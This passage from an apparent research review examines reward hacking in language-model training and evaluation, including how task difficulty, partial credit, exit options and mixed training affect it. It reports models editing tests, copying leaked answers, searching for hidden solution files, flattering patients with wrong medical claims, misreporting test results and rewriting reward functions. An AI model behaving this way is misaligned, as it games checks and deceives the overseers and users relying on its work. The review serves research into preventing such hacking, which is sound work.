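The 96.6% figure is evidence only that hacking was delayed. The larger model's runs with the rewritable tests averaged 193 steps, less than half the length of the runs in Wong and colleagues' programming experiment, so they can't show whether the new orderings would have kept hacking low indefinitely.

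A later onset can also mean that the model is learning more slowly in general. In one recipe, Deng and colleagues cut the learning rate by more than half. The simulator's median onset then matched that of the five real runs exactly, which suggests that those runs ended before hacking took over. The new orderings probably didn't delay hacking by slowing learning, because the models trained on them also wrote more correct programs before onset.

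### A hack that pays half as much

Wong and colleagues built a second task in which honest success always earned more reward than the hack, but the model still learned the hack. The model answered patients' questions from an online medical forum. Each question ended with a suggested answer, which was wrong half the time. For example, a patient who asked how habits such as smoking affect the teeth might add, "Doesn't smoking actually help strengthen my gums and protect against cavities?"

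An answer consistent with a real doctor's reply earned 1 point. A wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, and any other wrong answer earned nothing. A larger language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges 96% of the time in a check of 50 answers.

During training, the model learned to endorse patients' wrong suggestions, even though a correct answer would have earned twice the reward. It also used phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often, which the reward didn't directly encourage.

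A correct answer earned 1 point, but the model answered only 25% of these questions correctly before training, so an honest attempt earned about 0.25 points on average. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5 points and agreeing with a right one earned 1, so a model that always agreed would average 0.75. An honest model that ignored the suggestions would need to answer 75% of the questions correctly to match that.

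GRPO reinforces flattery for the same reason. If four of 16 answers to a question with a wrong suggestion are correct, four flatter the patient and eight do neither, the mean reward is 0.375. Each flattering answer then has an advantage of about 0.30, compared with 1.51 for each correct one, so training makes both more likely. Training starts to discourage flattery only when the mean rises above 0.5, the reward for a flattering answer.

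This counts against the idea that developers can prevent hacking just by increasing the reward for honest success. It is consistent with the theory that a hack declines only when honest work earns more reward *on average*, counting failures. Easier medical questions should therefore help, and there is some sign that they do. Wong and colleagues combined an easier set, on which the model started at 56%, with improvements to a monitor, a program that flags suspected hacks during training. The easier set contributed to a fall in flattery, but they didn't report results for easier questions without a monitor.

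Easier tasks didn't help in their third environment, where the model wrote short biographies and earned points for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. Inventing facts lost it some accuracy points but raised its total score. The researchers replaced the 500 hardest of 1,496 biographies with easier ones, which raised the average starting score from 1.28 to 1.53. In runs with one type of monitor, this made hacking slightly worse. As with the CoastRunners boat, hacking scored higher than good work, so making good work easier didn't remove the reason to hack.

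### A bonus for a secret word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from an AI infrastructure company, describes experiments with a hack that the model can add to honest work. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, to write short texts that meet up to nine requirements. A text about exercise, for example, had to have exactly five sentences, all in lowercase and without commas. The reward also included a hidden bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned:

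total reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × bonus

Here w is the weight of the bonus, and the bonus is 1 if the word "silver" appears and 0 if it doesn't. A model can usually include "silver" and still meet the requirements.

Prime Intellect kept the bonus the same and changed how the texts earned the task reward:

| How the text earns the task reward | Task reward during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
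|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meet the single easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Share of all requirements met | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Share of seven requirements met | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the task was too hard for the model, and almost as fast when the task was trivial. It spread slowest when the model was partly succeeding and could still improve. Prime Intellect explains this as the task reward and the bonus competing for a limited training signal. Training uses only whether each text scored above or below its group's average. If every text gets the same task reward, the bonus alone determines which texts score above average.

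The earlier calculation for bonus hacks under GRPO gives the same pattern, but the advantage in that calculation varies about twentyfold, while the slowest run here took only twice as long as the fastest. One likely reason is that the bonus can't affect training until the model uses the word by chance.

This result is consistent with the finding that programming problems protect against hacking when the model always solves them. Rewriting the tests earns nothing extra when the program is already correct, whereas the secret word always adds to the reward. Before relying on easier tasks, a developer would need to know which kind of loophole the model might find.

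Prime Intellect gives one figure for each setting and doesn't mention any repeated runs. Hacking can begin at quite different times in repeated runs of the same recipe, so the gap between 47 and 51 steps means little, and even the gap between 38 and 77 needs confirming. Room for improvement also doesn't fully explain the order, because the task reward rose further with all the requirements than with seven, yet the hack spread sooner with all of them.

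All five settings reached the halfway mark within the 100 steps of training, so easier honest reward delayed hacking in this experiment but did not prevent it. In the slowest run, the hack was still partial at the end, but 100 steps are too few to show whether it would have stayed that way.

In a further test, Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v". The model became more likely to adopt the hack, even though using "silver" now reduced its task reward. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule also made the honest task harder, and once the task reward stopped improving, the model pursued the bonus. A rule meant to block a particular hack can therefore encourage it if the rule makes the honest task hard enough.

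### Does partial credit help?

Another way to make honest reward easier to earn is to give the agent credit for partial progress. Such rewards are called dense, while rewards given only for finishing are called sparse. Dense rewards should make honest attempts more competitive with hacking, but they also give the agent more to exploit. In experiments, they have reduced hacking in some cases and increased it in others.

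Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report the most favourable result in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In 600 training runs across five purpose-built environments, they varied the reward's density, its complexity and how closely it matched the true goal. Dense rewards reduced hacking by 18.7%, and a close match to the true goal reduced it by 31.2%. The density figure comes from the first version, posted in July 2025, and should be cited to that version. The paper was revised in January 2026 and retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

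The result deserves little weight. The experiment used automatic detectors to identify hacking, and about 23% of the cases they flagged were false alarms. Some of the detectors compare the agent's reward with its true performance, so changing the reward's density could change what they flag even if the agent behaved the same. The paper also lists three purpose-built environments in its methods but five in this experiment.

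*WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) reports the opposite for an agent that learns to use websites. Training was stable with sparse rewards for correctly formatted answers and correct actions. When the agent got partial credit for text that resembled the right action, it learned to repeat the most common action in its prompts, such as clicking a particular button. Its average reward quickly reached about 0.6, then fluctuated as its answers shrank to almost nothing. When the agent got partial credit only for the details of an action, it kept generating actions after it should have stopped.

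In that experiment, the partial credit created the loophole, so the agent didn't have the same opportunity to hack in the dense and sparse settings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that every extra component of a reward is something new to exploit.

Wong and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, with the same rewritable test function in both settings. They rewarded the model in proportion to the number of tests passed, rather than giving 3 points only for passing every test. Hacking took over slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the runs ended with about as much hacking as those without partial credit. The model found the loophole just as early. At most, partial credit slowed the spread of hacking afterwards, since the first 50 hacks in each run got a lower average advantage.

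The researchers attribute the hack's lower advantage to a higher average reward, but under GRPO a higher average alone doesn't lower the advantage. Suppose one of 16 attempts gets full reward by hacking and the other 15 each pass exactly half the tests. The average is much higher than if those 15 had scored zero, but the hack's lead over the average and the standard deviation are both halved, so its advantage is still 3.87. Partial credit lowers the hack's advantage only if the honest attempts' scores differ. If eight of them pass 40% of the tests and seven pass 60%, the advantage falls to about 3.04. A reduction of that size would delay hacking modestly, in line with what the experiment found.

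Two of the runs with partial credit also collapsed into extremely long, useless answers, including one that had no loophole to exploit. With all-or-nothing rewards, runs collapsed only when a monitor was involved.

### Making the loophole harder to use

Developers can also leave honest reward as it is and make the hack harder to reach. Rats choose alcohol less often when it takes more lever presses to get, so one might expect a model to give up a hack that takes more work.

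Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems. The loophole was a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer. The easiest version stated the answer outright. In the others, the model had to do one to three steps of calculation to get it, so 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each added calculation slowed it down, but the reward eventually came close to the maximum in every version, so the extra effort delayed the hack without preventing it. Unlike a rat that has to press a lever many times for every dose, an agent in training finds the calculation easier with practice, and its reward isn't reduced for effort.

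Wang and colleagues conclude that a model will hack when the loophole is easier to exploit than the task is to solve, but they didn't test a hint that was harder to use than the task was to solve. Even the three-step hint was presumably easier. Testing a harder hint would show whether a model abandons a loophole once honest work becomes the easier way to earn the same reward.

A hack can also be hard to find because the model rarely does anything like it. Prime Intellect tested this by asking for a story about an ancient forest and giving a bonus for including a particular word, which differed between runs. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7%, and was still rising, when training stopped at step 100.

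These starting rates are rough because they correspond to only ten, two and one appearances in 640 stories. But they support the prediction that rarity delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, as long as the model tries the hack at least occasionally.

In programming, a low hacking rate before training doesn't reliably predict a late onset. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hardly hacked. Onset can depend more on how fast a hack spreads once the model has found it, and so on how strongly honest answers compete with it, than on how rare the hack was at the start.

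## Do trained models cheat less when a task is solvable or they may decline it?

Trained language models usually cheat more when honest work gets harder, and some cheat far less when they can stop and report that a task is impossible. Most of the experiments in this section use models whose parameters no longer change. Unlike the training in Wong and colleagues' runs, these experiments don't reinforce successful hacks, so any effect of difficulty comes from how the model already responds to the task.

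### Harder games

Roth and colleagues tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5) on three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the number of disks rose from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the harder boards started out more shuffled.

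Each game came with a simulated file system that contained two loopholes, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. In Wordle, for example, the bug made the game fill in any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word.

For most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs per difficulty level, so the individual rates are rough. Three hacks in ten runs, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The evidence for the trend is that it appeared across several models and games.

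Longer games could explain part of the rise. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so a model on a harder level has more turns to come across a loophole. Wordle doesn't have this problem, because its harder levels allow fewer guesses.

Raising the stakes had much less effect than raising the difficulty. Some prompts said the models would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and others said a different model would replace them if they lost. Neither changed the hack rate much, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under pressure. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking in all five models but didn't eliminate it. The ordinary prompts mentioned the file system without ruling out any files, so some of the hacking may have come from models that assumed they were allowed to use the solution file.

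Roth and colleagues also kept Wordle the same and made the solution file harder to find. The prompt gave the file's location at the easiest level, and the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys at the hardest. The hack rate fell at each step. Qwen and Kimi hacked every time when the prompt told them where the file was, and never otherwise. In Wang and colleagues' training experiment, by contrast, extra work only delayed the hack, because the model got better at hacking with practice. A finished model doesn't carry practice over from one run to the next, so the extra work continues to deter it.

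### The same loopholes with more honest work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis and similar computer work. One task was to search a large log for the identifiers of certain requests. The honest route took about eight tool calls (commands or programs the agent runs). In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data that already listed the identifiers and copied them in two calls.

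Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had two to ten times as much data, less time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions, which would be very unlikely by chance. The table shows eight of them. Its last column shows a calculation of what would happen if a model were equally likely to hack at every tool call, so that longer tasks simply gave it more opportunities.

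| Model | Hack rate, standard | Hack rate, hard | Expected from extra tool calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

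For the models that hacked most, the number of tool calls is enough to explain the whole increase. They may have been no more likely to hack on any given call and simply made more calls. For the models that rarely hacked, the increase is larger than the number of calls predicts, which suggests that difficulty itself mattered. This calculation is rough because it applies the same two medians to every model.

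The increases for the two Claude models have attracted attention because they start from zero, but each probably represents only a handful of runs. Thaman notes that neither increase is statistically significant on its own.

In another part of the benchmark, agents had to complete chains of up to seven steps, each using the results of the one before. Hack rates rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. In each family of tasks, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Up to that point an agent can check its own work, so Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when it can't tell whether honest work will pass. If so, uncertainty about whether honest work will be rewarded may encourage hacking, much as scarce rewards for honest work do.

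### Which programming tasks draw cheating?

*Coding or Cheating?* built 20 tasks from real changes to three large software projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each of nine models tried every task three times. The models could read the code but not change it, and had to work out a fix. They could not get the official fix, because the environment blocked the network and the project's history contained no later versions. The paper therefore counts attempts to find that fix.

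Models usually began honestly and started searching for the answer when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions of the code, then for deleted data in the project's history, and finally searched the rest of the computer. No model tried to cheat on the simple tasks of correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label for an image format. The number of models that tried to cheat tended to be higher on harder tasks.

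Models that got stuck could sometimes still solve the task honestly. On one FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the official project had fixed the bug and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code it had. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most restrained model. It met the paper's criteria on only one task, a build problem for which inspecting installed packages was reasonable.

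The paper measures difficulty only by proxy, using the standard deviation of the reward over repeated attempts. This shows how inconsistent the results are, so a task that no model can solve would look as easy as one that every model can solve. If a pass earned 1 and a failure 0, for example, a task that an agent passes with probability p would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 whether the agent passes 10% or 90% of the time, and zero whether it always passes or always fails. The paper's rewards are on a wider scale, since one task has a standard deviation of 1.025, but the paper also describes low-variance tasks as always solved or always failed.

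The link with cheating is also weak. Several models searched for the answer to a packaging fix for Arch Linux, although its standard deviation of 0.707 was not far above the email correction's 0.642. The finding that simple tasks drew no cheating is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how cheating changes with the honest success rate.

### What happens inside a model as failures build up

One possible reason difficulty leads to cheating is that the model registers that the task is going badly. In *Breaking Bad* (2026), Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues looked for such a signal in three open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

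The researchers had each model write short stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. In some stories the task went well and in others it went badly, but none involved cheating. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of story gave them a measure they call "task badness". As a check, they told the models that a fix had failed its tests a certain number of times. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but didn't rise with the number of seconds the tests had taken.

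They then gave the models tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of programming problems with tests that contradict the task description. A model can pass the tests only by cheating, for instance by editing them, which the instructions forbid.

In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. It barely changed over the same period in runs without cheating. It fell to 0.8% after the model had cheated. No particular level made cheating inevitable, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

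To test whether the signal causes cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues changed it while the model worked. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% of runs to 39%. On another, adding the same amount raised cheating from 41% to 87%. On the first task, a random change of the same size had no effect, but subtracting an unrelated emotion, nostalgia, reduced cheating to 83%.

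Honest success was impossible in all these runs, so a greater chance of earning honest reward can't explain why Qwen cheated less. Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted the description, but it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of submissions. The signal apparently affects how long the model keeps trying honest fixes that fail. Repeated failure could therefore be one way that scarce honest reward leads to cheating.

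Stronger subtraction stopped the cheating altogether, but only by making the model misreport test results. In 13 of 20 runs, it said that tests had passed when they had just failed. The moderate change was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so the natural signal probably explains only part of the cheating.

The results for the other two models were mixed. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 20%, but had no effect on a business task with ambiguous rules about copying a competitor's work. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had access to a forbidden function that returned the answer, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. But task badness in that model was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, and increasing it didn't produce more cheating.

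### Letting the model stop

A richer environment can also offer an acceptable way out of a hard task, like the food lever in a drug experiment. Zhong and colleagues tested this on the part of ImpossibleBench drawn from real software projects. Their prompt already told models to stop and explain if a test was wrong, but the software that ran the agents reported the failed tests and required the agents to continue.

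The researchers then let models that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time without it.

A model that declines a task also avoids further rounds of failure, and that alone might reduce cheating. But this probably explains only a small part of the result. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%.

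The exit worked very well for two of the models. However, asking for help was the correct response to every task in the test, so the experiment can't show whether an exit would reduce cheating on tasks that are hard but possible, where a model must decide whether to keep trying.

On a set of shorter contradictory problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt told it to pass all the tests, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that was wrong. With the second prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Permission to stop can therefore reduce cheating even when the model has no special way to decline the task, but less dependably than when it has one.

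In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. This is compatible with the link between difficulty and cheating, because the tests in the impossible versions contradict the description, so the honest success rate is zero however easy the original task was. The original difficulty affects only how hard it is to cheat, since a model may have to understand a lot of code before it can find a shortcut. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that models hack less when the loophole takes more work to use.

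### Rewarding models for admitting failure

Developers can also reward models for declining during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For example, some coding tasks needed hardware the model couldn't use, and some questions referred to missing images.

The trained model was much less deceptive than its predecessor, o3. It answered deceptively 17% of the time on coding tasks with an obstacle, compared with 47% for o3, and 9% of the time on questions about missing images, compared with 87% for o3. However, OpenAI measured whether the model misrepresented what it had done, so these rates would not include any loopholes it exploited openly.

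The ImpossibleBench results suggest that this training did little to prevent loophole use. GPT-5 had been trained this way but still cheated on 54% of the impossible software tasks until Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to decline them. That option was nearly as effective for o3, which OpenAI doesn't describe as having had the same training. Being able to decline during the task may therefore matter more than earlier practice in admitting failure.

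*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to reward declining without rewarding it too much. Agents earned 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, between 0 and 1, for falling back on a safe option. An agent that maximises reward should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c. With c = 0.4, it should decline any task it would solve less than 40% of the time.

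Ordinary policy gradient methods often failed to learn this. In a maze with an easily reached safe square worth 0.4, agents trained with GRPO soon went to the safe square every time. Once nearly every attempt ends in the same way, there is little difference in reward to learn from, so the agent stays stuck. Arora and colleagues replaced average reward with a different objective:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

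The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve tasks. The second also falls steeply as errors become almost certain. Trained with this objective, a small language model learned to decline selectively. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%.

None of these tasks had a loophole, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding agents for declining reduces hacking. The two-option model of training gives some reason to doubt that it does. Suppose a hack always earns 1, honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and declining earns 0.4. Declining is then the best alternative to hacking, which reduces the hack's lead in average reward from 0.9 to 0.6. Hacking would take 50% longer to spread, but it would still take over.

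GRPO could remove even this delay. If one attempt in a group of 16 hacks and the other 15 decline, the hack's advantage is 3.87, the same as when the other 15 all earn the same partial credit. A reward for declining should reverse the spread of a hack only if it exceeds the hack's average reward, which could happen if the hack often fails. The reward might also help if agents decline before they discover the loophole, but Arora and colleagues didn't test that.

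According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 report after each answer how well it had followed its instructions, and rewarded reports that were complete and accurate. This could help developers discover hacks, but it gives the model no alternative to hacking, since a model that hacks and admits it can collect the rewards for both the answer and the report.

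### What declining costs

An agent that declines every task has a hack rate of zero but completes no work, so any reduction in hacking has to be weighed against the honest work the agent no longer does.

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that the exit only slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. In the AIME experiment, the most cautious setting lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. With an error rate of 79.1%, the model had been solving at most 20.9% of the problems, so it lost at least one in seven of its correct answers. Whether the added caution is worth that loss depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

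Rewarding a model for declining doesn't always make it succeed less often. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. When the model earned a reward of 0.5 for surviving without clearing the board, it cleared the board in 77.4% of its games, compared with 67.4% when only clearing it was rewarded. It also hit mines about a third as often. The researchers suggest that playing safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

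*HERA* (2026) helped agents decline more impossible tasks and complete more possible ones without training the model. It repeatedly revised the harness (the software and instructions that connect a model to its tools) using matched pairs of possible and impossible tasks. Agents correctly declined 83.3% of the impossible tasks, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of the possible ones, up from 68.3%. So an agent that gets better at telling the two apart can decline more often without completing fewer possible tasks. The study didn't measure whether agents exploited loopholes, though.

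### Why restraint may not come from richer training

In the experiments on difficulty and on the option to decline, researchers changed the task but kept the model the same. The results are reasonable evidence that a given model cheats more when it can rarely succeed honestly and has no acceptable alternative. They don't show why some models cheat less than others, because the researchers didn't vary how the models were trained.

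Ability to succeed honestly doesn't explain why some models hack more than others. Across the 21 games in Roth and colleagues' full benchmark, Gemma 4 31B had the lowest honest win rate of 12 models, at 39.6%, but also the second-lowest hack rate, at 9.0%. Grok 4.1 Fast won 50.7% of its games honestly but hacked in 28.5% of its runs. Similarly, *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* found that GPT-5-mini hacked consistently once a task became impossible, whereas Llama 4 Maverick rarely did, although neither could succeed honestly.

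Training clearly affects how often models hack. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on imitating examples. On Thaman's standard tasks, V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, a bigger difference than harder tasks made in any model. But the two training processes differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much reward each model could earn honestly.

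Claude Sonnet 4.5's low hack rate could come from training on tasks it could solve, but it could equally come from penalties for hacking or from training environments with fewer loopholes. *Coding or Cheating?* favours the last kind of explanation, proposing that models learn to search for answers in environments that leak them. The paper didn't examine any model's training, so this is also a hypothesis.

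To test the effect of richer training directly, researchers would train copies of one model on easier and harder problems with the same loophole, then give every copy the same new tasks with loopholes that weren't in its training. Wong and colleagues trained their models this way, but tested them on new problems with the same loophole as in training.

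## Does adding more tasks to the training mix reduce hacking?

Adding more tasks does not reliably reduce hacking. Models trained on a mixture of tasks have still learned to exploit loopholes in some of them, even when most of the mixture had none. Variety can correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal, and it might discourage hacking if the agent can't tell which tasks have a loophole. But new tasks often have loopholes of their own, and developers who train on very broad mixtures still work hard to find and close loopholes.

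### Moving the coin

The best case for variety comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but had learned to go right instead of getting the coin.

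Software generated a new layout for each training level, but this variety didn't help because the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and moving it in more levels helped further. A weak incentive was enough, since an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its training reward. In the remaining levels, agents had no incentive to prefer the end of the level over the coin, because both were in the same place.

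*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then learned to find it anywhere. This was harder to achieve in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese around the upper right corner. Agents kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large.

CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that, so the agent lost reward by pursuing the wrong goal once the coin moved. In reward hacking, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour earns the reward. If an agent rewrites the tests on one set of programming problems, adding a second set with secure tests gives it a reason to solve the new problems, but no direct reason to stop rewriting tests on the old ones. Similarly, the other games that OpenAI suggested for the CoastRunners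 agent might teach it to finish races, but circling would still score more in CoastRunners.

### Can the agent tell which tasks have a loophole?

Adding tasks without a loophole could still reduce hacking if the agent can't tell them apart from tasks that have one, because an agent that tries to hack every task will fail those without a loophole.

The two-option model of training can be extended to cover this case. Suppose a share q of the tasks have a loophole. A hack earns 1 on those tasks and 0 on clean ones, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability s on either. If the agent hacks with the same probability e on every task, a plain policy gradient makes the log-odds of hacking grow at:

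rate of growth = 2e(1 − e)(q − s)

When every task has a loophole, q is 1 and the formula is the same as before. When the share of tasks with a loophole is smaller than the honest success rate, the rate is negative and hacking declines. For example, if a quarter of the tasks have a loophole, hacking spreads in an agent that can solve 10% of its tasks but dies out in one that can solve 40%. Clean tasks lower the rate because the hack fails on them, which reduces its average reward.

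Clean tasks discourage hacking only if the agent can solve them, since otherwise it loses nothing by trying the hack. Trying the hack must also make the agent less likely to solve the task. A program that solves the problem and also replaces the tests will still pass on a clean task, so clean tasks don't discourage that kind of hack.

The protection also disappears if the agent learns to recognise the loophole. With a loophole in a quarter of the tasks and an honest success rate of 40%, the average rewards are:

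| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Hack every task | 0.25 |
| Work honestly on every task | 0.40 |
| Hack only the tasks with a loophole | 0.55 |

Clean tasks can discourage the agent from hacking indiscriminately while rewarding it for learning where hacks work. Hackable tasks often have recognisable features, such as a test file the agent can edit or a leftover copy of the solution.

### Mixtures with a known loophole

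Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on two mixtures of math problems. In one, about a quarter of the problems came with a hint that gave away the answer. In the other, half of the problems had reworded instructions and an automatic checker that accepted any negative number as correct.

The model learned to hack in both mixtures, even when three quarters of the problems were clean. It could see the hints directly, and it could have learned from the change in wording where negative numbers would pass. The experiment was designed to test a method for detecting hacks, so it can't show whether the clean problems delayed hacking.

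In *Maco-RL*, researchers at Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained models with 27 billion parameters on a much broader mixture of code repair, terminal commands, office work and CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent builds a software feature from a written specification. In one early run on a mixture of tasks, the agent exploited leaked reference code in 12.33% of its CodeWorld attempts, and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

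Together, these two figures imply that honest attempts rarely succeeded. Even if every hack earned a reward, only about 29% of all attempts earned one, which puts the honest success rate at 19% or less. CodeWorld's tasks were hard from the start. A related model used to screen them failed all eight attempts on about 82% of them.

The agent still copied code in CodeWorld, even though it could earn reward honestly on the other kinds of task. Without a run on CodeWorld alone, we can't tell whether the wider mix made copying more or less common.

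Mixed training did improve the agent's honest work. The agent reached a peak score of 80.3% on a test of office tasks, compared with 76.5% for an agent that had trained on the same number of office tasks and nothing else. If practice on clean tasks also helps an agent honestly solve tasks that have a loophole, the agent gains less from a hack that replaces honest work. This indirect benefit of a wider mix would depend on the added tasks teaching skills the agent needs.

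### Rewarding honesty on other tasks

Some clean tasks reward good conduct as well as competence. An agent rewarded for honesty in conversation might become more honest in general and avoid exploiting loopholes.

An early test of this idea was discouraging. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained language models on a series of increasingly serious forms of gaming. A small proportion of the time, the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. Adding harmlessness training to the gameable tasks did not prevent this.

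In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried a stronger version with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it to follow a constitution, a written set of rules that included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether each answer followed the constitution.

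Even before the main experiment, this made the model hack less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". However, the model hacked about as often as the original model on impossible software tasks from ImpossibleBench.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the original model and the models that had learned the constitution on coding tasks that all had loopholes. On a set of shorter impossible problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the other models also learned to hack. Further runs added questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. Answers to these questions made up about a quarter of the text the model generated in each training step. The models hacked the impossible coding tasks as much as they did without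 the questions.

One likely reason is that the two kinds of task had little in common. The constitution questions needed a single conversational reply, whereas the coding tasks took many steps and involved tools. The researchers suggest that longer tasks, or more of them, might work better.

Another of their experiments somewhat supports this explanation. They trained models to answer harmful requests disguised as math problems, and in some runs they also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts. All of these prompts were requests for a single answer. After 120 steps, models that had learned the constitution answered the disguised requests about as often as the original model did. Those given the extra reward did so 65% of the time, which the researchers describe as a slowdown. Rewarding good conduct may therefore delay bad conduct on similar tasks, though answering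 a harmful request differs from exploiting a loophole.

The earlier constitution training had one lasting benefit. Even after learning to hack coding tasks, the models hacked about half as often as the original model on School of Reward Hacks. The training preserved honesty better on tasks unlike those where hacking had been rewarded. But on the impossible software tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of these models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where hacks were harder to spot.

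These results come from one model of modest size. Every coding task in training had a loophole, so the experiment didn't test what happens when most coding tasks are clean. Clean coding tasks would resemble the hackable ones far more closely than questions about a constitution do.

### Less misalignment doesn't mean less hacking

Varied safety training has a better record against emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehavior from hacking to other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious people.

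Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More diverse safety training reduced this wider misalignment.

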